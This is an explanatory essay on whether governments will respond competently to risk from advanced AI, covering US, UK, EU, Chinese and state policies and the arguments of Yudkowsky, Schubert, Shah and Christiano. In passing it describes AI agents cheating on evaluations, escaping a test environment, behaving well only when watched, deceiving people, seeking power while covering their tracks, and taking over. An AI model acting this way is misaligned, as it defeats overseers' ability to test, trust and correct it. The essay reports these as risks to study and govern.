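# Will governments respond competently to the risk from AGI?

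## What the dispute is about, and what governments have put in place

Companies are building AI systems that may match and then exceed people at most intellectual work, and governments may have to prevent a bad outcome. Researchers, forecasters and philosophers have argued for years about whether governments can do this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written about the danger since the early 2000s, expects them to fail. The philosopher Stefan Schubert, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah and the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett have expected at least a partial response. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has too, with heavy reservations. Others think governments will step in forcefully, but late.

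The dispute is mainly about how competently institutions will act, which is a separate question from whether things will turn out well. A government could do everything one might reasonably ask and still fail to prevent a disaster because the technical problem was too hard, or it could respond badly and get lucky. Someone who believes that safe AI is fairly easy to build can be optimistic about the outcome while expecting little of governments.

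Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Officials have no agreed test for when a system has reached that level, and two well-informed people can disagree about whether a given model has.

In this dispute, superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. In the United States the word also has an official meaning. According to the Commerce Department, President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, pointed out that the order changes the label but keeps the old legal definition. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives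 that people set, which probably includes spam filters. A federal office with "Super Intelligence" in its name may therefore have nothing to do with superintelligence as the term is used in the dispute.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. It differs from misuse, where a system does what a malicious person wants, and from failures that people can still correct, such as when an AI agent escapes its test environment and engineers switch it off an hour later.

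A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Since "most capable" is hard to define in a statute, lawmakers use something they can measure, such as the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the developer's revenue, or a score on a test of hacking skill. Each of these is a proxy for danger, so a dangerous model that took less computing power to train than expected would fall below a threshold based on computing power.

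### Four ways a response can fail

Governments may not notice the danger. Much of the evidence is held by a few companies, which can use their strongest models internally before anyone outside sees them. To notice in time, a government needs access to those models, prompt reports when something goes wrong, and staff who can tell whether an alarming result reflects a real danger or a badly designed test. Those staff also need a way to get their findings to officials with the power to act on them.

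Governments may also notice the risk and do nothing because they lack the authority or the will to act. Some office must have the legal power to halt a release or a training run, and the politicians above it must be willing to accept slower growth, quarrels with very rich companies, and perhaps the loss of ground to a rival country. President Trump has given this last concern as his reason for holding back, warning that controlling the pace of American laboratories would give China a significant advantage (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). A government that takes this worry seriously needs some way to get its rivals to slow down too, or at least a good argument that it can slow down first without falling too far behind.

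Even a strong, well-aimed measure can be useless if it comes too late. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them, and no later law can undo that. Legislatures are slow even when they are willing to act. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. Acting in time therefore depends a good deal on work that officials do before they are sure they need it, such as hiring experts, passing emergency powers and deciding which test result would trigger which step.

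Finally, authorities may address the wrong problem. Rules about what chatbots tell children may be good, but they do not address loss of control over AI, and a test of how well a model writes attack code does not show whether it would resist correction. This failure is the hardest to judge from outside, because doing so requires a theory of where the danger comes from. Compulsory testing is a sensible start if tests can catch a dangerous model, but if a capable model would behave well only while examiners were watching, testing might be worse than nothing, because it would give people false reassurance. This worry has some basis in practice, as the US government's testing centre has published a research post on AI agents that cheat on evaluations.

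A competent response has to get past all four, though not perfectly. How much imperfection is tolerable depends on how hard the underlying problem is, and optimists and pessimists probably disagree partly because they judge that difficulty differently. Someone who thinks modest precautions will suffice can count a clumsy, partial response as a success, while someone who thinks one uncontrolled superintelligence anywhere is fatal would count the same response as a failure.

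### What exists, 2023 to December 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. That November, the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a milder declaration, as did the European Union. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentioned unintended problems of control, but the declaration created no legal duties. Several governments later founded testing institutes and linked them in a network, now called the International Network for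 Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

In the United States, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, focuses on cybersecurity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The official text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of a model's cyber abilities to decide whether it is a "covered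 frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and under section 3(c), this part of the order cannot be treated as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance. The White House finalized the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some federal action has been mandatory. The administration required Anthropic to suspend access to one model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

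The federal centre for testing AI models began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's NIST. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which, as MeriTalk noted, dropped the word "safety". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Under all three names it has tested models by agreement with their developers, beginning with Anthropic and OpenAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before and after release. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre's remit is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity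 and chemical weapons as examples. Loss of control is not among those examples, although the centre has also issued advice on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

CAISSI has a small budget. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $16.053 million more, which would bring the total to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's hearing paper *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The committee has also backed a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the job would cost. The centre's leadership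 is also uncertain. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where officials complained of poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to a news report relayed by Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

The states have gone further than Washington in binding developers. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it sorted models by cost and size and ignored how risky their uses were. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety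 framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise the alarm. These incidents include loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury. Developers must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only in-house, which matters if the danger appears before release. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also starts in 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier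 AI*, July 2026).

Britain has focused on testing. In 2023 the government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial £100 million. That November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In 2025 the institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, which makes it several times the size of its American counterpart. It has examined models from leading American companies before release, sometimes jointly with the US centre, but no law requires companies to give it access. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Ahmed that the country had been testing for three years and that testing was "good but clearly insufficient". He has not proposed a law on superintelligence. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan argued copyright law already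 makes it illegal to train a frontier language model in Britain, and said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted by Breese thought the copyright claim overstated English law. Developers who train on unlicensed material risk being sued by its owners, but the law does not ban them from training a model.

The European Union has the broadest binding rules. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models need only the copyright policy and the summary, unless the model carries "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵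 operations, a tenth of the old American threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office and can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. A voluntary code of practice lists loss of control among the risks signatories must assess. But Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, says this exemption left it unclear whether the Act covered a 2026 breach by OpenAI's systems. It also puts the Commission's AI safety unit at about 40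 people.

China has binding rules for generative AI, but it addresses loss of human control in separate guidance that carries no penalties. The binding rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, have applied since 15 August 2023. They make companies that offer these services to the public responsible for content, training data and users' rights. Services that could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures do not apply to companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. The guidance on loss of control is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025 under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls in general terms for closer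 monitoring of AI risks and stronger safety supervision, but it gives developers no specific duty to keep their systems under control.

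## Why Yudkowsky and others expect governments to fail

Yudkowsky expects little of governments because of a general theory of why institutions leave fixable problems alone. He set it out in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a short book that takes most of its examples from medicine and science. An inadequate equilibrium is a bad state of affairs that persists because nobody able to change it gains by doing so. This can happen even when the people involved are clever and decent.

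Yudkowsky sorts the causes of failure into three groups. Sometimes the right decision would benefit other people, but the person making it would gain nothing and lose money or a career. Sometimes somebody knows what is wrong but can't convince the decision-maker, who hears from hundreds of other people with equally urgent complaints. The cause he stresses most is a bad Nash equilibrium, in which each person is making the best choice they can given what everyone else is doing. For example, scientists send their work to prestigious journals because universities hire people who publish there, and universities hire those people because the best scientists publish there. Everybody might prefer a different system, but whoever switches first loses out.

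### The babies and the soybean oil

His main example is intravenous feeding for babies who cannot digest food. Since the 1960s, American hospitals had used soybean oil as the fat in the mixture. The oil is rich in omega-6 fats and contains none of the omega-3 fat that a growing brain needs most, and many babies fed it for long periods developed liver disease. Boston Children's Hospital tried fish oil instead. Of 42 infants with liver damage given fish oil, three died and one needed a liver transplant. Of 49 given soybean oil, twelve died and six needed transplants. The infants were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of fish oil, but the difference is very large for a change of ingredient.

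Yudkowsky then asks why other hospitals did not switch, and looks at each group that might have fixed the problem. A big trial would have settled the matter, but researchers had little reason to run one because journals and universities reward discoveries much more than replications. That left a few dozen small studies, which many doctors never heard of. Parents could not look for a hospital with better results because hospitals mostly did not publish them. A company could not sell the better mixture because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved it, and approval was slow and expensive. Politicians could have changed the FDA's rules, but they avoid subjects that journalists treat as unserious, and voters cannot easily tell a true complaint about fats from a crank's. So even someone who understood the biochemistry and saw what was wrong could find nobody with both the power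 and a reason to fix it.

The FDA approved the fish oil, Omegaven, on 27 June 2018, after the book came out, according to Harvard Medical School's *Intravenous Lipid Emulsions*. It approved a mixed-oil alternative for newborns in March 2022. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Preterm Nutrition Consensus* (2025) still found too little evidence to recommend the mixed oil definitively for short-term feeding, which suggests that the right answer was less obvious than Yudkowsky made it seem, at least for some babies. He had already dropped his previous favourite example, infections from tubes placed in large veins, which a five-item checklist could halve. He stopped citing it when he found that hospitals were at last adopting such precautions and infections had fallen by 43 percent.

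So both failures eased, after years of avoidable deaths. The theory seems to explain delay better than it predicts permanent inaction. Yudkowsky's examples are also a biased sample, because he went looking for failures. His book mentions that anaesthetists cut their patients' death rate by a factor of a hundred once they tracked outcomes, and that European regulators approved fish oil well before the FDA did. But delay alone may be enough to justify pessimism about AI, and one competent regulator helps less when a careless company in another country can endanger everyone.

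AI has several of the features that Yudkowsky describes. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and a government that slows its own companies worries about China. The benefits of caution are spread over the whole world, while the costs fall on a few rich firms that can afford lobbyists. But the comparison is too gloomy in one respect. An FDA official's own life did not depend on what was in the feeding bags, whereas a president who believed that superintelligence would kill everyone would have a personal reason to stop it. Much therefore depends on whether leaders come to believe that superintelligence is this dangerous in time to act.

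### Why there may be no alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017), Yudkowsky argues that people misunderstand what a fire alarm does. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, since most alarms are false. It is useful because it creates common knowledge that there may be a fire. Everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows, so nobody looks foolish by walking out.

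He based this on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room through a vent. Some students sat alone, some in groups of three, and some with two actors who pretended not to care. Of the students who sat alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those who sat with the actors. Five of the eight groups of three real participants never reported it, even when they were coughing. Students alone noticed the smoke in about five seconds, while in the groups more than 20 seconds passed before anyone did, according to a psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico. The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing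 is wrong.

Eight groups is a tiny sample, but CNM cites a 2011 meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues, covering more than 105 studies and 7,500 people, which confirmed the general finding that people help less when others are present. The effect was smaller when the need for help was clear, and in some situations extra bystanders made people more likely to help. A government is also very different from three students in a room, since it can pay people to watch for smoke.

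Yudkowsky's argument depends on the signs of AGI staying ambiguous, and he gives several reasons why they would. Even the people closest to a breakthrough misjudge it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. Milestones are also hard to interpret, because when a machine masters chess, people learn partly that chess was easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky concluded that no sign short of an actual AGI would make everyone agree that it was time to act. He also doubted that a shock would help much, because an institution incompetent enough to get something badly wrong would probably mishandle the next warning too. He calls this the law of continued failure.

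The essay has held up in one respect but not in another. Yudkowsky imagined that shortly before AGI, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and people still disagree about how close AGI is. But he also expected that worrying aloud would stay embarrassing, and it hasn't. Hundreds of scientists and the heads of the leading companies signed the extinction statement in 2023, with no single alarming event to prompt them. Yudkowsky himself calls the lethal danger of AGI "a fairly commonly accepted view" in a revised version of one of his essays, which MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) last updated in May 2025.

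Katja Grace (2021), who founded the research group AI Impacts, had raised this possibility in *Beyond fire alarms*. She pointed out that people became cautious about the ozone hole, recombinant DNA and nuclear weapons without a single moment when worry became acceptable. Opinion can shift gradually, through surveys of experts or through people who speak up early, and she suggested that those who want action could try to build alarms themselves. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing will move people before AGI exists, but a weaker one to the worry about timing, since gradual persuasion takes years and the last stages of AI development might go faster than that.

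### A world without a plan

Yudkowsky had become much gloomier by the time he wrote *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists 43 reasons to expect that AGI would kill everyone. Most are technical, but in the last two he criticizes humanity's response. In item 42 he writes that there is no plan, and that a world that was going to survive would have written one decades ago. In item 43 he writes that our situation is "not what a surviving world looks like" and describes what one would look like. Its leading people would look for the flaws in their own proposals instead of leaving that to others, as ours do. Half the physicists who went into string theory would have gone into AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Anyone who raised a possible planet-wide danger would get either a plan or a reason not to worry, never "an uncomfortable shrug".

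Item 43 is mainly about scientists and the people building AI. It does not mention governments, so it is indirect evidence about how they will respond. If the people who know most about the danger cannot organize themselves to deal with it, one might expect less of officials who know about it second-hand. But a legislature can forbid something without producing brilliant alignment research.

Two months earlier, on April Fools' Day, Yudkowsky had announced a strategy he called "Death with Dignity". Since humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard, he wrote, people should aim to improve its chances anyway and take pride in doing so. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival:

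dignity = log₂ (p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that humanity survives.

On this scale, raising the probability from 1 percent to 2 percent adds about one unit, and so does raising it from 50 percent to 67 percent. Someone who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless therefore still has a reason to work on it. Yudkowsky also wanted to stop people from comforting themselves with convenient assumptions, such as that alignment will be easy, and then planning only for a world where those assumptions are true. He warned against desperate or violent schemes, which he expected to make things worse. Christiano, who rejects much of Yudkowsky's outlook, agrees with him about log odds and convenient assumptions. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and AI strategist, has disputed whether survival takes that much dignity.

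### How much of this is about governments?

Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications for many years, argued in 2023 that the expectation of ruin rests mostly on strong claims about alignment and deployment, meaning how hard it is to make a powerful AI safe and then use it before somebody else releases an unsafe one. He denied that MIRI's pessimism is really a theory of politics, which readers of these essays often conclude. His list of ten basic reasons for alarm supports this, since nine concern AI or the state of the technology and only one concerns the world's failure to take the problem seriously.

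If safe superintelligence would take decades of careful work that almost nobody has begun, an ordinary government response would fall short. One can therefore expect disaster without believing that officials are unusually stupid, so optimists who reply that governments usually muddle through are not addressing Bensinger's argument.

Still, he probably understates how much the pessimistic case depends on the social claim. A technology that nobody can make safe kills people only if somebody builds it. In the revised essay that MIRI hosts, Yudkowsky writes that humanity can't just decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He argues that if the leading developers all held back, weaker ones would catch up, "unless computer hardware and computer software progress are both brought to complete severe halts". A pessimist therefore has to predict whether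 governments could impose such a halt.

### What COVID-19 showed

The COVID pandemic is the best recent test of how governments handle a large and fairly novel danger. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) wrote that in 2019 he had been "50-50" on whether humanity would rise to such a challenge, and that COVID had lowered his confidence. He thought there was a good chance that the world would respond to AI "in a totally unproductive way" even if experts agreed about the risk.

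Yudkowsky had reason to be discouraged by the pandemic. Experts had warned of one for decades, but the United States still lost weeks in February 2020 because the first test kits from its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were faulty. Governments were also slow to learn from the experience. Members of the World Health Organization didn't adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and they did so without the United States.

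The COVID-19 vaccines are evidence against expecting governments to fail. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, the first volunteer received a trial dose in March, and Britain authorized a vaccine on 2 December. The previous record for developing a new vaccine was about four years. Governments helped by paying for factories before anyone knew which candidates worked, and a cynic would not expect them to spend so early.

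It is debatable how far either half applies to AI. With vaccines, governments paid companies to do what they already wanted to do, and trials showed clearly within months whether the vaccines worked. Controlling AI would mean stopping companies from doing something profitable, perhaps before anyone has been hurt. Lockdowns may be the closer comparison. Once hospitals were filling up, many governments shut down much of their own economies within a few weeks, which few people would have thought politically possible in 2019. COVID is mildly encouraging if AI first causes a similar period of visible and limited harm, but not at all encouraging if the first serious failure leaves no chance to respond.

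### Doing without governments, or slowing down

Yudkowsky reasoned that if governments will fail, someone else has to prevent the disaster. This led him to the idea of a "pivotal act", in which whoever first builds a controllable AGI must use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example, in the version at MIRI, is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. He says he does not advocate this and means it only to show roughly how much power the task would take.

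Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who once worked at MIRI, objected in 2022 that a laboratory does harm merely by planning to disable its competitors by force, because the plan gives rival companies and foreign states a good reason to fear it, race against it and keep their own work secret. He preferred to spread the work among many actors, with researchers convincingly demonstrating the danger and governments, which have the legitimate authority to control hardware, enforcing the restrictions. Christiano argues that a laboratory strong enough to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, so existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly and effectively they would respond. Christiano grants that getting governments to restrict AI by ordinary means would be an unusual success by historical standards,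 but he thinks the probability is much higher than the one Yudkowsky gives to survival overall. If Christiano is right, political work was the better option all along.

Grace went further in her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She complained that people who feared extinction had barely considered asking anyone to stop, because they assumed that nothing can hold back a valuable technology. She listed many that people have held back, including nuclear power, human cloning, genetic modification of people, gene drives and geoengineering. Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s and then agreed on rules for them. American regulators prevented human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus for about thirty years, although the bacterium kills roughly half a million people a year. She also questioned the idea of an arms race, arguing that if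 the winner's own AI is likely to kill the winner, racing is in no one's interest, whatever the other side does.

Some of her cases are weak. Few countries wanted human cloning very much, and none of the technologies had nearly as much money behind it as AI does. But the vaccine example suggests that the failing Yudkowsky describes could be useful. The same kind of institutional rigidity that kept fish oil from sick babies also kept a potentially valuable vaccine from being tested. Governments that are bad at fixing problems can still be good at blocking new technologies, which may be what AI requires. However, the FDA bars a product until the company proves its case, while an AI developer in most places may go ahead unless an official finds grounds to intervene.

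### MIRI bets on governments

MIRI has since turned to appealing to governments, an approach that its founder Yudkowsky's writings had seemed to rule out. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and said that states should be prepared to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, said the institute would put policy and public communication ahead of the technical research it had done for two decades. MIRI had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and had found the public and policymakers more willing to listen than it expected. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that asks governments for an international halt.

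MIRI's governance researchers followed in November 2025 with a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Members would register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and would outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence. Because the parties would not trust one another, much of the draft deals with tracking chips and checking what they are used for. The paper concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

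This is consistent with the earlier pessimism, because someone who gives a treaty a small chance, and every other plan a smaller one, should work on the treaty. "Death with Dignity" recommends doing so. The terms also match Yudkowsky's older writing, in which limits on chips together with limits on research are an exception to the rule that holding back only buys time. The publicity has a basis in *Inadequate Equilibria*, where he describes how a subject such as gay marriage can stay politically untouchable for years and then open up quickly once a few prominent people speak plainly and come to no harm.

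The law of continued failure is harder to reconcile with the treaty, which needs several rival governments to start acting competently at about the same time and to continue for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their book that humanity has so far avoided nuclear war, which many informed people once thought inevitable, because leaders understood that they would lose it too. That is a fair precedent, but governments negotiated limits on nuclear weapons only after the weapons had destroyed two cities, and MIRI is asking them to act on an argument, before any comparable disaster.

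## Why others expect a partial or a forceful response

Stefan Schubert thinks people who foresee a disaster often forget that others will foresee it too and do something about it. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), he called this mistake sleepwalk bias. Marx, for example, assumed that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a bloody revolution. Other forecasters predicted that the world would run out of resources, or that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Schubert thinks most or all of these could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

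Schubert gives two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. People also confuse predictions with warnings, which are claims about what will happen unless somebody acts. This confusion can be useful. Everybody knows that somebody will do something, so a warning that begins "if no action is taken" alarms nobody. A flat prediction of disaster is more effective, and if it works, people act and the disaster doesn't happen. Schubert later mentioned another possible cause, which the social theorist Jon Elster calls the younger sibling syndrome: we do not readily credit other people with as much foresight as we have ourselves.

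One objection is that Schubert picked cases that ended well, and a commenter on his post replied with several that ended badly. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War. German generals had resolved never to fight on two fronts again, but then invaded the Soviet Union while Britain was still undefeated. The Titanic took over two and a half hours to sink, and the crew still failed to fill the lifeboats. Before 2008, traders took risks because they believed the monetary authorities had tamed the business cycle. Schubert answered that he had never denied that people sleepwalk into disaster, and had claimed only that they do it less often than forecasters expect.

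That reply is fair, but it needs evidence about forecasts in general, and Schubert had only a handful of examples. Another commenter pointed out that a proper test would check how a representative sample of predictions and warnings turned out. Some of Schubert's disasters may also not have happened even if nobody had acted. Italy did little about the millennium bug and fared about as well as countries that spent heavily. And human extinction can't appear on a list of past disasters, so any such list will look reassuring.

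The comments led Schubert to add five conditions under which sleepwalking is more likely, and these are probably the most useful part of his essay:

1. The disaster arrives too fast for people to react.
2. People cannot easily tell whether it is coming. He gave the financial crisis as an example, and "possibly AGI".
3. People can see it, but voters care more about other things, as with climate change.
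4. Conflict or free-riding keeps people from acting together, as in 1914.
5. The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

Superintelligence could meet all five. Schubert also suspected that forecasters do not distinguish enough between situations where sleepwalking is plausible and those where it isn't, so someone who accepts his general argument should still expect more sleepwalking than usual with superintelligence. He said that other considerations could outweigh the bias, and that people who study existential risk might already have overcorrected for it. He warned that optimistic predictions can also be self-defeating, if they lead people to relax.

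### Rohin Shah's 90 percent

In August 2019, Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, guessed that there was roughly a 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans". He gave the estimate in an interview published as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He assumed no additional intervention by longtermists, who give great weight to the far future and did much of the early work on AI risk. He called the estimate extremely rough and had not adjusted it for other researchers' opinions. It excludes misuse and other ways AI might cause a catastrophe.

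Shah's main reason was that AI would improve gradually, so systems would fail in small ways before they could fail in fatal ones, and researchers would fix the underlying fault instead of patching over it. He expected developers to be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. He mentioned fairness as a precedent. After somebody noticed that AI systems were treating groups unequally, a great deal of research followed. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, and Shah thought they were right to because the benefits outweighed the harm.

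Shah thought that if AI did cause extinction, it would almost certainly deceive people first. In that case, he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier system deceiving people in a less harmful way. He also expected more capable systems to become easier to understand, because they would come to use concepts that people use. When an interviewer asked whether engineers might mistake deception for an ordinary malfunction, Shah said this was possible and that he had no particular argument against it.

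The estimate therefore depends mostly on the people who build AI. In Shah's account, the outcome could be good even if a government were quite useless, provided the companies noticed their mistakes and had time to correct them.

In September 2026, Shah, now at Google DeepMind, and his colleague Anca Dragan criticized how quickly OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Financial Times. They were worried by a decline in how much of the model's reasoning people could follow. They thought that commercial pressure could weaken companies' incentive to reverse this decline, and that regulation could help. But they also thought that companies could keep building more capable models if they designed them to be transparent. This is still fairly optimistic, but it includes a role for governments, whereas Shah's 2019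 reasons relied mostly on developers.

### Paul Christiano's forecasts

Christiano was nearly as hopeful as Shah in his own interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, in August 2019. He estimated that failure to align AI would make the future about 10 percent worse in expectation, but called this "kind of a random number" and said it would be higher if AI came soon. He was counting on several "saving throws", a role-playing game term for last chances to escape harm. There might be no real alignment problem, or people might solve it by trial and error or on paper in advance. If all that failed, they might still decline to build AI that would destroy everything they valued, especially if somebody could show them clearly that it would.

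He noticed a weakness in this reasoning, which is that the saving throws are correlated. A society too incompetent to solve the technical problem is also more likely to fail to coordinate. He added that seeing how institutions handled comparable problems could change his mind. COVID was one such problem, and it lowered his confidence.

By 2022 Paul Christiano shared much of Yudkowsky's pessimism about society. He wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that there would probably be no strong consensus about the danger until AI already posed a meaningful existential risk each year. He called not building powerful AI a difficult policy problem because it requires a kind of international coordination that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. But he gave ordinary political work better odds than Yudkowsky did. He argued that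 preferring a pivotal act would require extreme confidence about the details of the policy situation, and he did not think Yudkowsky knew enough about government to be that confident.

Christiano later led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and in September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He thought AI might fully automate AI research within several months to several years, and that in the six months after that, the field might make more algorithmic progress than it had in nearly a decade. He also worried that because companies train AI agents to maximize reward, the agents might seek power and cover their tracks.

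He did not think the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and believed that doing so would take coordination within and between countries. In the meantime, developers could do a good deal on their own, including slowing down and sharing evidence about the risks.

Christiano was gloomier still in November, when he gave the Hinton Lectures, three talks in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reported the first of them. Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be in charge, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A few days later he discussed the odds in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). His numbers are easy to misquote because each depends on a different condition.

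| Date and source | Estimate | Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026, Christiano | 4% within one year, 15% within three | Catastrophic loss of control | All things considered |
| November 2026, Wells | "Something like a coin flip" within three years | AI takeover | Development continues as fast as possible |
| November 2026, Patel | Nearer 10% than 1% within one year | AI takeover | None stated |
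| November 2026, Patel | Significantly more than 10% within one year | AI takeover | Developers go full speed, without precautions that would slow them much |
| November 2026, Patel | Perhaps one in three within one year | Superintelligence | The current path, with no slowing |

Christiano's two most comparable estimates are 4 percent and about 10 percent, both for the coming year, so his short-term estimate more than doubled in about two months. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he raised it partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. The coin-flip estimate does not replace the 15 percent, because it assumes that nobody slows down. Part of the gap between them presumably reflects Christiano's expectation that somebody will. He said he hoped governments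 would slow development sharply, but that the risk would stay "exceptionally high" even then.

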